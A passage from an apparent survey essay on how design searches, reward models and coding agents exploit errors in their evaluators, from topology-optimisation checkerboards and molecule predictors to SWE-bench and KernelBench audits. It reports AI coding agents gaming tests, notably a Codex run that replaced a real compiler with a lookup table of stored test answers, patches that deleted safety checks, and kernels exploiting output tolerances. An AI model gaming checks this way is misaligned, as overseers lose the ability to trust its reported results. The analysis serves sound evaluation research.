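Studies from 2025 and 2026 have retrained language models with new random seeds, mostly to see how stable the models' ordinary results are. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs and found that language modelling was largely stable. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) used three seeds to test 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and a tenth of the gaps were above 0.16. The few phenomena with large gaps tended to have low accuracy.

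*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the probability of the next word. During training, the models became more alike and then diverged. The larger models then slowly converged again, at a rate that increased with size, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more content. Each rare word contributes little to the training score, so the score may only weakly constrain how a model handles it.

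Repeating training data can also increase the differences between models trained with different seeds. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) trained small models (80 million parameters) with five seeds. Without repeated data, error on new text had a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.01 or less. When the models trained on the same data 32 times, the standard deviation was slightly higher, reaching 0.06 on a collection of books.

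Fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task, can be much less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five random seeds on standard language tasks. On one task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.2). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe and found that results varied between runs by about twice the error bar researchers usually report. A team that compares two recipes with one run each can therefore mistake a lucky seed for a better recipe. However, these runs differ in their ordinary test scores, so they are not examples of models with equal scores.

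These experiments do not establish how much the largest current models would vary on stress tests if their developers retrained them. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that size reduces this variation, but the BiT networks still varied despite their size and extra training data.

### From trained models to design search

Engineers can use the same protocol. They can run a search 20 times, keep the brackets with nearly equal scores, and test them for buckling or ask someone to install them. They should also vary the starting shape and the encoding, because a new seed may leave both unchanged. If the evaluator is a trained model, such as a reward model, they can also retrain it with new seeds.

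The balance between free drift and directional distortion may be quite different in a design search than in these experiments. A design search may score thousands of candidates with the evaluator and keep the winner, whereas D'Amour and colleagues did not train their networks on the ordinary test or use it to select the best of thousands. Exploits and lost safety margins should therefore be more common in a design search.

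Miller and colleagues' explanation of the line also applies less well to design search. Their theory assumes that the shift is unrelated to the model. But selecting brackets by simulated stiffness also selects for errors in the simulation, so the difference between simulation and reality is related to the choice of bracket.

Of these experiments, the work on Camelyon17 by Teney, Oh and colleagues comes closest to varying the strength of the search. Longer training usually made the classifier worse at the new hospital.

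## Experiments: designs scored by simulations and learned models

A design search uses its evaluator at every step, so a small error in the evaluator can affect the whole design. In one well-understood case, structural engineers traced a strange pattern in their designs to how the simulation handles a single square of material.

### Checkerboards

To design a bracket, a topology optimisation program divides the available space into a mesh of small cells, called finite elements, and decides which of them to fill. The mesh limits the evaluator's resolution. Programs often returned structures with regions where solid and empty cells alternate like a checkerboard. Sigmund and Petersson recount in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (1998) that engineers first took these regions for some kind of optimal fine structure. In *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization* (1995), Díaz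 and Sigmund compared the simulated stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material, and concluded that the simulation overestimates the checkerboard's stiffness.

The simplest elements are squares with a node at each corner. The simulation calculates how the nodes move and interpolates the movement between them, so the sides of each square stay straight. Two solid squares that touch only at a corner share a node, so the simulation treats them as firmly joined. In a real sheet, they would meet at a point with no width, which can carry almost no load.

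We can calculate the error. When the simulated sheet stretches evenly, two diagonal neighbours pull on their shared node with equal and opposite forces, so the joint doesn't give way. Each solid square then resists as strongly as it would inside a solid sheet. Since half the squares are solid, the checkerboard in the simulation has exactly half the stiffness of a solid sheet in every direction. No real arrangement of the same amount of material can be stiffer, and parallel bars reach half only along their length.

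This error leads a common search method to favor checkerboards. The method lets each cell have any density ρ from 0 to 1 and gives it ρ^p times the stiffness of solid material. With p = 3, a half-dense cell has only an eighth of the full stiffness, which discourages in-between densities. A checkerboard of solid and empty cells uses the same amount of material but is scored at half the full stiffness, four times as much. The search can therefore raise its score by alternating cells wherever a structure needs some material but not a solid block. Because the error comes from the element's formula, not the random seed or starting shape, the pattern recurs across runs. Sigmund and Petersson report that it also appears in three-dimensional designs and with the other main search method of the time.

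Forcing the checkerboards out lowers the best simulated score, just as forcing the zinc coating back on does. The forcing check therefore shows that the pattern raises the score, but it took a separate calculation of the stiffness to show whether the higher score was justified.

One remedy is to improve the evaluator. Elements with eight or nine nodes have extra nodes along their sides, so the sides can bend and the material near a shared corner can give way. Sigmund and Petersson say that these elements mostly prevent checkerboards but take substantially more computing time. With the ρ^p method, however, they work only if p is small enough, below 2.29 in one example. At p = 2.29, half-dense material has about a fifth of the stiffness of solid material. If a checkerboard and half-dense material score equally at that value, the better elements still give the checkerboard about a fifth of the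 full stiffness, when its real stiffness is close to zero. Reducing an error may therefore not be enough if the designs that don't benefit from it score even lower.

Another remedy, a filter that Sigmund introduced in 1994, changes the search rather than the evaluator. At each step, the program estimates how much adding material to each cell would improve the score. The filter replaces each estimate with a weighted average over the cell and its eight neighbours, so neighbouring cells no longer get opposite instructions. It removes checkerboards very effectively, but Sigmund and Petersson warn that with rules of thumb like this, nobody knows exactly which problem the program is solving. The evaluator still scores checkerboards too highly, so a search without the filter would find them again. They also advise against smoothing only the final picture, as much commercial software did automatically,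 because this hides the pattern without dealing with its cause.

A finer mesh alone produces a different bracket, rather than the same one with smoother edges. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam designed on 600 elements and then on 5,400, and the second design has many more thin members. The simulation is basically right here, because splitting the same material around more holes generally makes a structure stiffer. Optimizing for the score therefore favors ever finer detail, which is hard to manufacture. Limiting the total length of the structure's edges stops this and also makes checkerboards weaker as the mesh gets finer.

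The same problem can have different designs that perform equally well in reality. Under a simple pull in one direction, one thick bar is as good as several thin ones with the same total cross-section. A more accurate simulation cannot separate these designs, but a minimum thickness requirement can rule out the thin bars.

### Molecules and control models

Engineers can calculate a checkerboard's stiffness by another method, but chemists often have to make a molecule to check its predicted properties. They train a model on molecules that laboratories have already tested, then search for new ones that the model scores highly.

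Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, designed an experiment to detect whether such a search exploits the model's errors. They used three public datasets, each recording which molecules are active against one protein (EGFR, JAK2 or DRD2). They split each dataset into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules and trained three models:

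- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and the search used its score.
- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

All three models were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and a molecule's score was the share of trees that classified it as active. Renz and colleagues ran three kinds of search ten times each. One mutated and combined molecules, one used a neural network to generate them as text, and one searched through numerical representations of possible molecules.

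An active molecule should score well with all three models. Instead, the optimisation score rose while the two control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches exploited features specific to one model or to one half of the data. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, questioned this conclusion. The three models have similar overall accuracy, but they may still give high scores to different molecules. The datasets are small. The EGFR dataset has only 40 active molecules among 842, and each EGFR model was trained on about 20 of them.

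Langevin and colleagues repeated the experiment but first set aside a tenth of each dataset and added close chemical variants to it. The models already gave different scores to these molecules, though no search had optimised them. The difference between the optimisation score and the data-control score grew with the optimisation score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. For EGFR, the held-out molecules with the highest optimisation scores had values between 0.5 and 0.6, but their data-control scores were below 0.2. This is the optimiser's curse, which appears even when someone only picks the highest-scoring molecules from an existing list.

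### Disagreement or exploitation?

To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to compare molecules made by the search with other molecules that have the same optimisation score. Suppose the other molecules that score 0.6 have an average data-control score of 0.2. If the search's molecules at 0.6 also average 0.2, the search has only selected on an unreliable score. If they average 0.05, it has found features that raise this one model's score.

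Langevin and colleagues made such a comparison. For each molecule from the search, they drew ten control scores from held-out molecules with a similar optimisation score and calculated the range that should contain 95 per cent of control scores. The control scores of the molecules from the search never fell below this range, so the earlier disagreement could explain the whole gap.

The test is lenient because the range describes single molecules, while the scores compared with it are averages over many. An average can fall a long way without leaving such a range. On EGFR, the method also has no ordinary molecules to compare with those that the search raises to scores above 0.6.

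Their second experiment tested more directly whether the search causes the gap. They built two tasks in which the models agreed from the start and ran the same searches, so any gap that opened would have been caused by the search. For a protein called ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they kept the old data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three training molecules at the end of each branch, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise a single molecule. In both tasks, the optimisation and control scores stayed close throughout the search.

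But Langevin and colleagues also changed the starting molecules. The original searches started from a random sample of ChEMBL, a large chemical database, while the new ones started from the held-out molecules, which resemble the training data. They argue that this is the right way to run such a search, and they may be right. But a search that starts near the data may stay where the models are reliable, so the change in starting molecules could also explain why the gap disappeared, in addition to or instead of agreement between the models. Running the new models from the old starting molecules would show how much each change contributed.

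Langevin and colleagues showed that the gap in the original experiment is not enough to prove exploitation, though they say exploitation remains possible. Whether or not it occurred, several models pass the same accuracy test, and the choice among them determines which molecules the search returns. Renz and colleagues' stopping rule helps in both cases, but keeping half of a small dataset for a control model makes the optimisation model worse.

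Molecules could also be bad even when the models agreed. In the two new tasks, too, the neural network that wrote molecules as text produced repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which chemists would not want in a drug. Control models trained on the same kind of data can all miss the same flaw, such as a molecule that nobody can make, because none of them measures it.

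Researchers who also simulate the laboratory can compare a model's score with a known answer. Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, used a neural network in place of the laboratory, so they could look up the "real" activity of any molecule. They trained predictors on a small sample, searched for molecules with high predicted scores, and checked the ones they found. Many were false positives, even when the predictors had excellent measured accuracy. The activity of real molecules may be harder or easier to predict than activity simulated by a network.

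Some errors in chemistry are predictable. Docking programs simulate how well a molecule fits a protein, and they tend to overrate greasy molecules, which stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) reports a search that used only the docking score and returned such molecules. It was a single run, meant to illustrate a weakness chemists already knew about. Like the checkerboard, this error is built into the evaluator, whereas a random forest's errors can change with its seed.

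### Searching without new tests

In offline model-based optimisation, a program has a fixed set of designs with measured values and can't test new ones. It trains a model to predict a design's value, then uses gradient ascent to change a design in small steps that raise the predicted value.

Suppose a workshop has only ever made brackets whose two arms are equally thick. Let x1 and x2 be the thicknesses, and let a bracket's true value be x1 + x2 − 10(x1 − x2)², where the squared term accounts for the twisting that unequal arms cause. A model that predicts 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 fits the workshop's records perfectly, as does any other weighted sum of x1 and x2 whose weights add up to 2. Gradient ascent on 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 thickens the first arm three times as fast as the second.

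| Added to arm 1 | Added to arm 2 | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

A model with the weights swapped would thicken the second arm instead. The seed determines which arm gets too thick, but either way the search moves beyond the designs with data, and the bracket gets worse. Real designs can have thousands of dimensions, and workable ones may occupy only a thin slice of the design space, so a search can leave that slice in many more ways.

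Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed how the model learns. During training, their program repeatedly takes designs from the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model, to find out where a search would go. It then lowers the model's predictions for the designs it reaches. If f(x) is the prediction for design x and y is the measured value, the training minimises

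½ × average of (f(x) − y)² + α × (average f over designs reached by ascent − average f over the dataset).

The first term makes the model fit the data, and the second lowers its predictions for designs that look better only because the search has moved away from the data. In the bracket example, for a given fit to the records, the second term is smallest when the two weights are equal, and gradient ascent then keeps the arms equal too. The real search starts from the best design in the dataset and also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training has corrected the model's predictions.

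Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the model will on average not overestimate the designs that the search reaches. The proof relies on assumptions about how smooth the functions are and how the network learns. If α is too large, the search can't leave the dataset. They set α indirectly, through a limit on the difference in the second term.

The experiments covered seven tasks, including the design of proteins, DNA sequences, superconductors and robot bodies. Each method produced 128 designs and was scored by the true value of the best one. The normalised average over all tasks was 0.985 for conservative models, 0.852 for gradient ascent on the average prediction of several models, which was the next best result, and 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. On one robot-design task, plain ascent reached only 0.293, although the dataset already contained a design worth 0.565.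 An evolutionary search on that task averaged 1.214, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.732 over eight trials.

On the three protein and DNA tasks, the conservative models did about as well as plain ascent, and slightly worse on one of them (0.945 against 0.977). Their gains came mainly from tasks with many continuous dimensions. In the hardest of these, the design was the 5,126 weights of a robot's controller, and the dataset had only 3,200 examples. The conservative models scored over 1.3 times as high on that task as the best earlier method.

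Recording the best of 128 designs also overstates how well every method performs, because finding the best one requires the true values. An engineer who can build only one bracket would care more about the typical design. In three of the seven tasks, the "true" value came from another trained model, which may also have errors. A good result on those tasks shows only that the designs score well on a second model, as when a molecule passes one of Renz and colleagues' controls.

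Trabucco and colleagues also recorded the true value at every step of the ascent. With conservative models, the gains lasted over a wider range of steps than with plain ascent. This matters because an engineer working offline can't see when the true value starts to fall, just as the website's score in the third section didn't show when to stop.

### Reward models with different seeds

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train a chatbot on a reward model's scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and training then shifts the chatbot towards answers unlike those in the pairs.

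In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour, tested how much the choice of reward model matters. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, identical except for the random seed. They then trained each copy further as a reward model with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models. They did this for three sizes of T5 and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing faithful summaries of news articles.

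The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest T5 size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was no more than 1.2 points for any size or task.

In their first search, a chatbot wrote up to 64 answers to a prompt, and one reward model picked the best. The other reward models, like Renz and colleagues' controls, then scored that answer. As expected, the model that picked the answer rated it highest. Models that came from the same copy of T5 also overrated it, while models from other copies gave it clearly lower scores. Larger models showed this gap too. When two models from different copies each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

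The copies differed only in their starting weights and their samples of the same training text. Much of the error therefore came from an arbitrary choice in the first stage. As with the gender bias in BERT, changing only the later seed would not reveal most of this variation.

They also trained a chatbot on one reward model's score and measured how well the reward models agreed during training. At regular intervals, the chatbot wrote five summaries of each post, and every reward model ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot was weak. This partly answers the objection that Langevin and colleagues raised about molecules, because the models disagreed more after optimisation than before it. However, part of the fall may have occurred because the chatbot's five summaries became more alike, which would make any two models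 less likely to rank them in the same order.

### What averaging removes

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can combine several of them. In the bracket example, if one model has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and another has weights of 0.5 and 1.5, averaging them gives weights of 1 and 1, and the arms stay equal.

Reward models must be put on the same scale before their scores can be combined. The training data only record which of two answers is better, so adding the same number to a model's scores for all answers to a prompt fits the data equally well. This is harmless when the model is used alone. But suppose one model gives two answers scores of 1 and 3, and another gives them 103 and 101. The models disagree about which answer is better, but a rule that takes the lower score for each answer will always use the first model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues put the models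 on the same scale by adding a small penalty that keeps each model's scores near zero.

They then combined the scores of five models at a time, using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. The last of these lowers an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Groups of five did better than single models, and groups built from different copies of T5 did better than groups that shared a copy. To judge the results, they used a larger reward model trained on the same data. Because its errors might resemble those of the smaller models, they also had the results judged by a separate language model that had never seen those data.

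Averaging the scores of a group of models did not remove every defect. Chatbots trained for faithful summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the models in a group scored these answers too highly, so their average was too high as well.

Averaging more models would not solve this, because averaging does not reduce the error they share. Suppose half the variance of each model's error is common to all the models and half is independent. Averaging five models leaves 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 60 per cent of the original variance, and averaging 100 models leaves 50.5 per cent. With five models, the shared part is already five sixths of the remaining variance. A search that exploits the remaining error will therefore mostly exploit the shared part, and produce much the same defect whichever seeds the developer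 used.

Averaging over models trained with new seeds can help trace a defect, as retraining does. A defect that remains after averaging probably came from something the models share, such as the preference data, the general training text or the type of network. The developer has to change one of these to remove it, for instance by collecting ratings that penalise padding.

Coste and colleagues (2023) had been more optimistic about ensembles, which are groups of combined models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the earlier study used artificially generated preferences, while their own study used preferences from people. Human raters may have consistent tastes, such as preferring longer answers, that every reward model learns.

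Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises several attempts. In one, the models share a single network and differ only in their final layer. Another study found that adding small sets of adjustable weights throughout the network protects better against exploitation than varying the last layer alone. A third approach averages the weights of several reward models into one model, which takes no more computation to run than any of them. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, work on the second and third approaches had used only models that share their first stage of training. Sharing that stage saves computation, but in the experiments with T5, repeating it with new seeds made the ensembles most effective.

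## Experiments and audits: programs scored by test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Programs that pass every test get the same score, as the two leap-year rules did. These ties are easy to examine because running another test on a finished program takes almost no effort, whereas testing a new molecule usually means making it.

### Repair by deletion

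Researchers in automated program repair have dealt with this problem for more than a decade. A repair program starts from software that fails at least one test and looks for a change, called a patch, that makes every test pass. GenProg, a well-studied example, deletes code or inserts code copied from elsewhere in the same software, and builds on the candidate patches that pass the most tests. Its developers reported patches for 55 of 105 defects in C programs such as PHP and gzip.

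*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked GenProg's 414 published patches. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests they had been reported to pass. The rest had passed because of faults in the testing setup. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally means "no error", and did not check the image. The script that checked the PHP test results was a PHP program that ran on the patched version of PHP, so a patch could crash the script and still count as a success.

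Most of the 110 patches that really passed were also wrong. GenProg produced a correct patch for only two of the 105 defects, and 104 of the 110 patches only deleted code or made the program leave a function early. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so a patch could eliminate the failure by removing the feature. In one libtiff defect, a safety check on large numbers rejected input that it should have accepted. No test depended on the check working, so the patches deleted it, which reopened a security hole that lets a remote attacker run code on the machine.

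Deletion appeared in nearly every successful run, but a correct patch passes the same tests and so scores just as well. Forcing the search to keep the feature would therefore leave the best possible score unchanged. The more likely cause is the set of patches GenProg can make. A later repair system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could make only three of those patches. To see how much GenProg's more elaborate search added, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

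They also reran GenProg with repaired test scripts and extra tests that exposed each wrong patch. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to rule these out, it found none. The added tests had removed the bad patches from the top class, but the search couldn't reach the correct ones. An engineer who gets no patch at least knows that the defect is still there.

Letting the search try more kinds of patch does not necessarily help either. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe Long and Rinard's study of two later systems, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A larger search space contained more correct patches, but a search that stopped at an early passing patch found fewer of them than it did in a smaller space.

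### Judging patches with a second suite

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured how wrong passing patches tend to be, using 998 faulty programs that students had written for six exercises in a first programming course. Each exercise had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and software generated most of the other to run every branch of a model answer. GenProg and a similar tool searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the other suite on those patches. For both tools, the median patch passed 75 per cent of the tests in that second suite.

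Repair was riskiest for programs that already passed most of the tests, since a patch was more likely to lower their score on the second suite than to raise it. Giving the search a larger share of the instructor's tests improved the patches.

Patches that the tools built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones, even though the generated tests ran every branch of the model answer. Tests that cover one correct program may still miss the mistakes in a different, faulty program. The students' own corrections overfitted about as much as the tools' patches, although the students could see only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed.

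The programs were short, with model answers of 13 to 24 lines and suites of six to ten tests, so a program that fails only two tests can score 75 per cent.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar but much larger experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write files and run programs. The 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

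For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code and a visible test suite that it can run as it works. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and a held-out suite tests features in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The agent can read in the specification that users will combine features. Each task also has a reference program that passes both suites, so a perfect score on both is possible.

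Zhao and colleagues define the gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. They measured it in about 2,000 runs of OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex), Anthropic's Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and the open-source agent OpenCode (with several other models). In most settings the visible scores were close to 100 per cent, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method.

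The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). Task size is still a poor predictor of the gap, with an R² of 0.21. One reason for the growth may be that larger tasks don't have more visible tests. Tasks under 10,000 lines and tasks over 25,000 lines both have about 50 on average, although the larger reference programs are about nine times as long. Another may be that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features.

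Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had smaller gaps. The visible score did not show this difference, because weak and strong models did almost equally well on it.

More search did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap was small at first and grew in later steps. The worst gaps lasted throughout the search and often widened. An extra step can fix a real fault, but it can also add a special case that only makes one more visible test pass.

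Zhao and colleagues compared three search methods. AIDE builds a tree of program versions and extends the best-scoring one. Linear keeps revising a single version and returns the last. Autoresearch also revises a single version but keeps the best-scoring one. No method was best in every case. With Codex, AIDE had the highest held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. Zhao and colleagues work for Weco AI, which makes AIDE, and some of them helped write the paper that introduced it. They therefore had an interest in the comparison, though its results don't clearly favour AIDE.

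AIDE also produced the most striking failure, on a task to write a C compiler. Partway through one run, Codex had a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Codex later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" looked up each test and printed the stored answer. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE kept it because of its higher visible score.

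The tests produced a wrong ranking, rather than a tie, only among the programs the search had found. Banning lookup tables would not lower the best possible score, because the reference compiler passes every visible test. But the ban would have lowered the best score in this run from 97 to 53 per cent, so the forcing check would have given the wrong result here, as it can with the strut in a short run.

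### Gaming or inability?

In Zhao and colleagues' own classification, deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare, although the researchers call the gap a measure of "reward hacking", which suggests that the agents gamed the tests. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. One database program had separate code for joining, grouping and filtering. It passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, partly because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

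A programmer who makes mistakes but does not game the tests would also leave a gap, because tests that combine features are harder. If each feature works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs four features passes only 81 per cent of the time, 14 points less than a test of one feature. The larger gaps of weaker models fit this explanation, since weaker models make more mistakes on the hard parts. The growth of the gap during a search is also ambiguous, because a program that does not run yet fails both suites and has no gap.

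One of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out suite unchanged. This should close the gap if the agent could already combine features but had no reason to, but not if it lacked the ability. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. Some of the gaps seem to come from missing incentives and others from missing ability, and extra visible tests help mainly with missing incentives.

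Claude's C Compiler, which was not part of the main experiment, is the clearest case of a missing incentive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program under human supervision, using a public suite of over 900 C programs as tests, and the compiler passes all of them. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on their compiler task, it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. It handled over 97 per cent of the valid programs that combined features. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The public suite contains only valid programs, so it provided no incentive to reject invalid ones.

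The same result shows a weakness in SpecBench. About a fifth of the held-out compiler tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, but the paper describes the visible tests as covering ordinary features such as arithmetic and pointers. Part of the gap on this task therefore comes from a feature that the visible tests left out entirely.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Developers of coding agents mostly compare them on benchmarks whose tests come from real software projects. The best known is SWE-bench, which collects reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code, but not the tests used to evaluate its patch. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that human experts checked for fairness.

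Keeping the tests hidden stops an agent from tailoring its patch to them, but it doesn't make them more thorough. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmers changed when they fixed the problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full set of tests on passing patches from three agents, and 7.8 per cent of the patches failed.

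They then looked for differences that the existing tests would not reveal. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests on which the agent's patch and the human patch behave differently. It found such a test for 29.6 per cent of the patches. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. According to Wu and colleagues, 22 were certainly wrong, four were correct and 51 remained uncertain. The share of wrong patches among those that behave differently could therefore be anywhere from 29 to 95 per cent.

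Counting only the cases they are certain of, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 per cent of passing patches are wrong. The agents' reported success rates would then be 6.4 percentage points too high (6.2 in the paper's abstract).

One of the wrong patches closely resembles the deletions that GenProg made. SymPy, a mathematics library, was rejecting valid points with an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not allowed, but only when the user had switched off automatic simplification. The human patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off, so the library accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. No test in the benchmark included such a point.

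Many agents now write their own tests before they submit a patch. Wu and colleagues warn that a test and a patch from the same model may share a misreading of the problem, in which case the incorrect patch will pass the test.

### Tests that reject correct patches

A test is too loose if it accepts wrong programs, which leaves them in the top class, and too narrow if it rejects correct ones, which removes them from it.

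Wang and colleagues examined patches that had passed, so they could find only tests that were too loose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) instead examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular details of the code that the description didn't mention, and in another 18.8 per cent, they checked for behaviour that the description had left out.

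In one of these tasks, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function any other name fails. In another, the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three fixes even though the description covers only one of the problems.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to have narrow tests. It represents about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The tasks that OpenAI did not audit may include more such tasks.

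Narrow tests also favor models that have memorized the original patch. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had thought almost impossible. In one, the tests needed an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the Django web framework had added this setting in version 4.1. OpenAI probed three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original patches. A developer who picks the model with the best score may therefore be picking the one that has memorized the most about these projects.

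OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27 per cent of the benchmark). In a separate review, engineers judged 249 broken (34 per cent).

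At these rates, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must be passing some broken tasks, amounting to at least 8 to 14 per cent of all tasks even if it solves every sound one. Loose tests could account for some of these passes. The engineers named low coverage, which lets incomplete patches through, as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1 per cent. Lucky guesses and memory could account for other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solution from the project's stored history.

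The same article describes a task whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole benchmark that judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which also counted tests that were too loose.

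### Faster because it does less

A program that exploits gaps in an ordinary test suite can at best tie with a correct one, because no score is higher than a full pass. If the benchmark also rewards speed, such a program can rank above every correct one, because skipping required computation can make it faster.

GPU kernels are small programs that run on graphics chips and do most of the arithmetic in AI models. In the benchmark KernelBench, a language model receives a slow reference version and must write a faster one. The benchmark compares the outputs of the two versions and then measures the speed-up. Researchers have found gaps in both steps.

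KernelBench accepts an output that differs from the reference by up to about 0.0001 at one level of numerical precision and 0.01 at a lower one. One task is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The list is so long that the largest correct fraction is about 0.000004, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes at either precision. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that a model wrote kernels that exploited this tolerance even though it was under no pressure to improve its score. An automatic check for cheating missed them because it detected only calls to existing libraries. These kernels first appeared by accident, but a search that rewarded speed would tend to keep them.

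*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a model to write kernels, found that KernelBench ran the reference first and then let the new kernel reuse the memory that held the reference's answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already in memory. The fix was to run the new kernel first.

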